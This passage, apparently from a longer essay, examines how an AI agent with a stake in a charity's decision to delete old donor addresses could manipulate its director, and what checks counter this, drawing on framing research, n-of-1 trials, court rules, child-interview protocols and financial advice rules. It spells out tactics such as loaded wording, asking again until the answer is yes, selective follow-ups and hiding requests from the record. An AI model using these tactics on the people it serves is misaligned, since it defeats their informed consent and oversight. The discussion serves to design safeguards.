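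*The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) suggests that such inferences are enough to produce wording effects, and that blocking them may prevent the effects. So the agent could state the comparison openly, for example by writing that sorting by hand would get 97% right but take two days.

An agent with a stake could exploit these implications. Leong and McKenzie (2018), in *Friend or Foe?*, had 73 pairs of students play a game in which one student chose between equivalent descriptions and the other made a guess based on the choice. When both scored for a correct guess, the choices were informative and the guessers used them. When the student choosing the description scored only for wrong guesses, the choices stopped being informative and the guessers stopped relying on them. A director who doesn't know about the agent's stake has no reason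 to distrust its choice of description. The agent could also defeat the check by writing a weak opposite description, such as "A few records may need another look." Someone else should write both descriptions.

### Memory and false consistency

If the director says yes to both descriptions, the agent can't conclude that the wording made no difference. The director may have remembered the first yes and repeated it, which would be *false consistency*.

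Respondents can remember an answer they gave much earlier in a long questionnaire. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, asked people to reproduce an answer they had given about 20 minutes and 127 questions earlier. Sixty percent succeeded, and the researchers estimated that 17% did so from memory. The others who succeeded could have worked it out from their opinion or guessed. Longer gaps within the survey made no difference, and neither did a one-minute task meant to disrupt memory. A director will probably remember a decision about the charity's own records for much longer than survey respondents remember a point on a scale.

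Remembering an earlier answer matters because people tend to avoid contradicting themselves. In *A Taste for Consistency and Survey Response Behavior*, Falk and Zimmermann (2013) found in three surveys that adding questions changed people's answers to later, related ones, which they attribute to a wish to be consistent. In one case, the share who agreed that a murderer should stay in prison for life fell by more than 20 percentage points. An agent with a stake in the answer could put the favourable description first, get a yes, and then present the repeated yes as proof that its wording was harmless. A coin toss would stop the agent from choosing the order, but the director would still remember the first answer.

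Memory does not always hide a wording effect. In three experiments, Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018), in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, found framing effects even when the same people answered both versions with no delay or filler questions in between. It is therefore worth looking for a contradiction, but consistent answers are only weak evidence that the wording didn't matter. Suppose that 40 directors in 100 would accept the tool under one description and reject it under the other if they couldn't remember their first answer, but that half of those 40 remember it and repeat it. Then 80 of the 100 answer consistently, and 20 of those 80 gave an answer that depended on the wording. Consistent answers lower the chance that the wording mattered only from 40% to 25%.

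### Returning to the choice later

The agent could also wait a few days and ask again with the options in a different order. If the answer changes, the first choice may have depended on which option came first or on what the director was thinking about that day, but the director may instead have really changed their mind. An agent with a stake in the answer could also ask again only after a refusal, which would turn the check into another way of asking until the director says yes.

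A developer could prevent this by scheduling the second request before the first answer arrives and allowing the deletion only if the director agrees both times. If the answers are independent, a director with a 20% chance of agreeing each time would approve the deletion 4% of the time, compared with 67% when the agent may ask up to five times. A director with a 90% chance would still approve it 81% of the time.

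This rule favours keeping the addresses, which would suit a provider that charges for storage by the record. The bias is acceptable when the director can still delete the records later, but not if keeping them would also have permanent consequences, such as breaking a promise about personal data.

### Restating the choice and showing the conclusion

The agent can ask the director to describe the choice in their own words and name any options the agent left out. This tests their grasp of the whole decision, whereas the probes described earlier tested single words. A director who replies, "Either we delete them or we go on paying for postage," evidently hasn't thought of archiving. But the director can't name an option they have never heard of, and an agent that gains from deletion could accept the reply as complete. Someone with an independent list of the options would have to check the reply.

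The agent can also show what it has concluded from the director's answers. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey studied this in *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), using a robot arm that shows people two movements and asks which they prefer. Suppose the robot knows where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question may compare a low movement that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't. An onlooker would wrongly think the robot was still unsure about stacking.

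Habibian and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the question with the highest value of:

information expected from the answer + λ × probability that the person would correctly infer what the robot has learned

The weight λ sets how strongly the robot favors questions that show the person what it has learned. With λ at zero, it chooses questions only for the information it will gain. With a very high λ, it asks questions that display its knowledge but may teach it little. The researchers assume that people take the robot to be uncertain about whatever varies between the two movements and sure of whatever stays the same. In an online survey, 50 people correctly identified from such questions what a robot had and had not learned.

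In an in-person study, 10 people judged that a robot using the combined formula learned their preferences about as well as one that sought only information, and they found its questions easier and more revealing. In another study with 10 people, the researchers prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. When it asked questions that sought only information, people were unsure whether it had learned anything about their preferences. When it asked the combined questions, they recognized that it had learned where to put the cup but not which cup they wanted. These are small studies of physical movements, and the robot had nothing to gain from a particular answer.

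The charity's agent could write, "I think you want to keep anyone who might still help, but I don't know whether that includes volunteers." This lets the director correct a wrong conclusion, though the experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that people check less carefully when a reply reflects something they have already discussed. An agent with a stake in the outcome could also use what it shows the director to mislead them. For example, "Should I delete them today or after the appeal?" offers a choice only about timing, so the director may assume that they have already agreed to the deletion.

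### Records of every request

A record of the conversation should include every time the agent asked, not just the request that got a yes. Suppose half of all directors would want the deletion on reflection and say yes 80% of the time, while the other half would not want it and say yes 20% of the time. If the record shows one request and one yes, there is an 80% chance that the director wants the deletion. If it shows four refusals and then a yes, and the answers are independent, the chance is only 1.5%:

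(0.2⁴ × 0.8) / (0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.8⁴ × 0.2) = 0.015

A charity's treasurer who saw only the final exchange would be badly misled. The treasurer also needs to know what the agent told the director between requests, because an important new fact could justify the change.

A reviewer with a complete record can find repetition, loaded words and missing options, but can't tell from it what the director understood or would have said to a fairer question. An agent with a stake in the answer could keep some questions out of the record by asking them through another channel, or reword a request so that it looks new. Separate software should therefore keep the record and group requests by the action they would authorize.

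### Trials with one patient

Doctors use a *single-patient trial*, or *n-of-1 trial*, to find out which treatment works for a particular patient, whatever the average result. The patient alternates between two treatments, or between a treatment and none, and doctors measure the result each time. *Application of n-of-1 treatment trials in schizophrenia* likens this to ordinary trial and error with extra protection against bias. Doctors balance or randomize the order and, where possible, conceal which treatment the patient is getting. If a drug acts slowly, they leave a *wash-out* period for its effects to fade before measuring the next treatment.

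An agent could apply the same logic to wording. Suppose it asks the director every week for 40 weeks whether to run the sorting tool on that week's new contacts. Independent software randomly selects 20 weeks in which the request says the tool sorts "90% correctly", and in the other 20 the request says "10% wrongly". The director approves 16 requests with the first wording and 10 with the second. The gap of 30 percentage points is about twice its standard error of 14 points, so the wording probably affects this director. But a test with 40 requests can detect only a very large effect.

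The method needs the subject's underlying state to be stable. According to *N-of-1 trials*, it suits chronic conditions, but not illnesses that clear up by themselves or rarely cause symptoms. The director's attitude to the tool would likewise have to stay much the same for 40 weeks. If a donor complained about a wrongly deleted record in week 12, the director might refuse most later requests under either wording.

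The trial also needs one treatment to have no lasting effect on the response to the next. *Comparison of Aggregated N-of-1 Trials with Parallel and Crossover Randomized Controlled Trials* found in simulations that such *carry-over* can increase false positives, especially in single-patient trials. When the treatments are different wordings, carry-over would probably hide a real effect instead. A drug eventually leaves the body, but a director who has read that the tool gets 10% of records wrong may remember this whenever the agent writes "90% correctly".

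The decision about the 4,000 old addresses can't meet these conditions. If the director says yes, the records are gone and the agent can't ask about them again. Asking about another group next month would involve a different decision about different people. A trial on routine requests might show that the director is sensitive to failure rates, which would be a reason to state both rates when asking about the old addresses. But it would not show how the director would have answered the other wording of that question.

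An agent with a stake in the outcome could stop the trial when the results suited it, or use the results to choose the wording that gets a yes. The developer could fix the trial's length in advance and give the results to the director instead of the agent. Even a fair trial would show only which wording gets more approvals, so it couldn't establish which answers are right.

### Leading questions in court

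Some professionals question one person when much depends on the answer, and they can't run trials on that person first. Their professions instead restrict how they may ask and give someone else the power to intervene.

Under Rule 611(c) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, lawyers generally should not ask leading questions of a witness they have called, but may ordinarily do so when cross-examining the other side's witness. A friendly witness may accept the answer a leading question suggests, while a hostile one has reason to resist it. The director, who relies on the agent and wants the job done, is more like the friendly witness.

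Courts manage without a neutral questioner, and everyone in the room knows that both lawyers want particular answers. The opposing lawyer enforces the rule limiting leading questions by objecting, and the judge decides whether to allow the question. Appeal courts very rarely overturn a verdict because of leading questions, so the rule depends on someone objecting at the time. The evidence for the rule is mostly indirect. Research on witnesses shows that suggestive questions can produce false answers, but it doesn't measure how well objections prevent them.

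By the time a lawyer objects, the witness has already heard the suggestion. Having a colleague review the agent's question before it is sent, as proposed earlier, would avoid this problem.

### Protocols for child witnesses

Investigators who interview children about suspected abuse often have no other witness, and a careless question can plant a false detail. Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2007), in *A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness*, review research on a protocol they helped develop at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development. Interviewers start with open invitations and use narrower questions only when essential information is still missing. Applied to the charity, the types of question would be:

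| Type of question | Example for the charity |
|---|---|
| Invitation | "Tell me what you'd like to happen to the old addresses." |
| Cued invitation, about something the person mentioned | "You mentioned the Christmas card. Tell me more about that." |
| Directive question, asking for a particular detail | "Who gets the card?" |
| Option-posing question, raising something new | "Do you want to keep the volunteers?" |
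| Suggestive question, which the protocol strongly discourages | "You want the others gone, don't you?" |

Experts had recommended open questions for years, but interviewers rarely used them. Training taught interviewers the recommendations but hardly changed how they asked questions, and many wrongly believed they were following the advice. But in field studies in the United States, Britain, Canada and Israel, interviewers who used the protocol asked at least three times as many open questions, and about half as many option-posing and suggestive ones, as interviewers did without it in comparable interviews. About a quarter of the details still came from those riskier questions.

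This is the best evidence from any of the three professions, but it mainly concerns the questions. Investigators seldom know what happened, so Lamb and colleagues rely on laboratory research and a few field studies that could assess accuracy to argue that more open questions lead to more accurate accounts.

Police forces and child-protection agencies decide whether their interviewers must use the protocol, and reviewers can check the transcripts. Continued feedback seems essential. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* that improvements can fade quickly once feedback stops.

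Sun and colleagues also tested whether ChatGPT could ask suitable questions. They showed a short film to 78 children aged six to eight. An untrained person then interviewed some of the children, and ChatGPT interviewed the others through a researcher who presented its questions. The proportion of recommended questions was about the same in both groups. ChatGPT asked fewer questions and obtained about as much correct information in total, with less false information. The amount of false information per question did not differ, so ChatGPT may have obtained less of it only because it asked fewer questions.

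An agent could follow the protocol's order by asking the director to explain what they want before it proposes anything. It would still have to bring up archiving, because the director is making a decision, not just recalling an event. An agent with a stake in the decision could follow the protocol and still steer the director. If the director mentions both the postage and some loyal donors, "You mentioned the postage. Tell me more about that" is a permitted cued invitation, but it develops only the case for deletion. A reviewer would have to check which remarks the agent followed up as well as how it worded its questions.

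### Suitability questionnaires in financial advice

Financial advisers are more like an agent with a stake, since some earn more when a client buys a particular product. Before recommending investments, advisers in many countries must ask about the client's finances, experience, aims and tolerance for risk. European Union rules require firms to use questions that clients are likely to understand and to check the answers for obvious inaccuracies. The adviser must also give an ordinary client a written explanation of how the advice suits them, much as the agent could show the director its conclusions. National regulators enforce these rules by inspecting firms' records and imposing penalties.

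Evidence from Canada suggests that an adviser can collect a client's answers and still give much the same advice to everyone. Advisers there must also ask about risk tolerance, but Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017) found in *Retail Financial Advice* that the adviser's identity explained more of the differences in portfolio risk than the client's risk tolerance, age and other characteristics did. Advisers' own investments strongly predicted what their clients held. The study did not compare advisers with and without the rules, so it can't show whether clients would have fared worse without the questionnaires.

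The charity's agent could do the same by asking thoughtful questions about donors and volunteers and then proposing deletion whatever the director said. The director could guard against this by having the agent state in advance what it would do after each possible answer. If every answer led to deletion, the director would know before replying that the questions made no difference.
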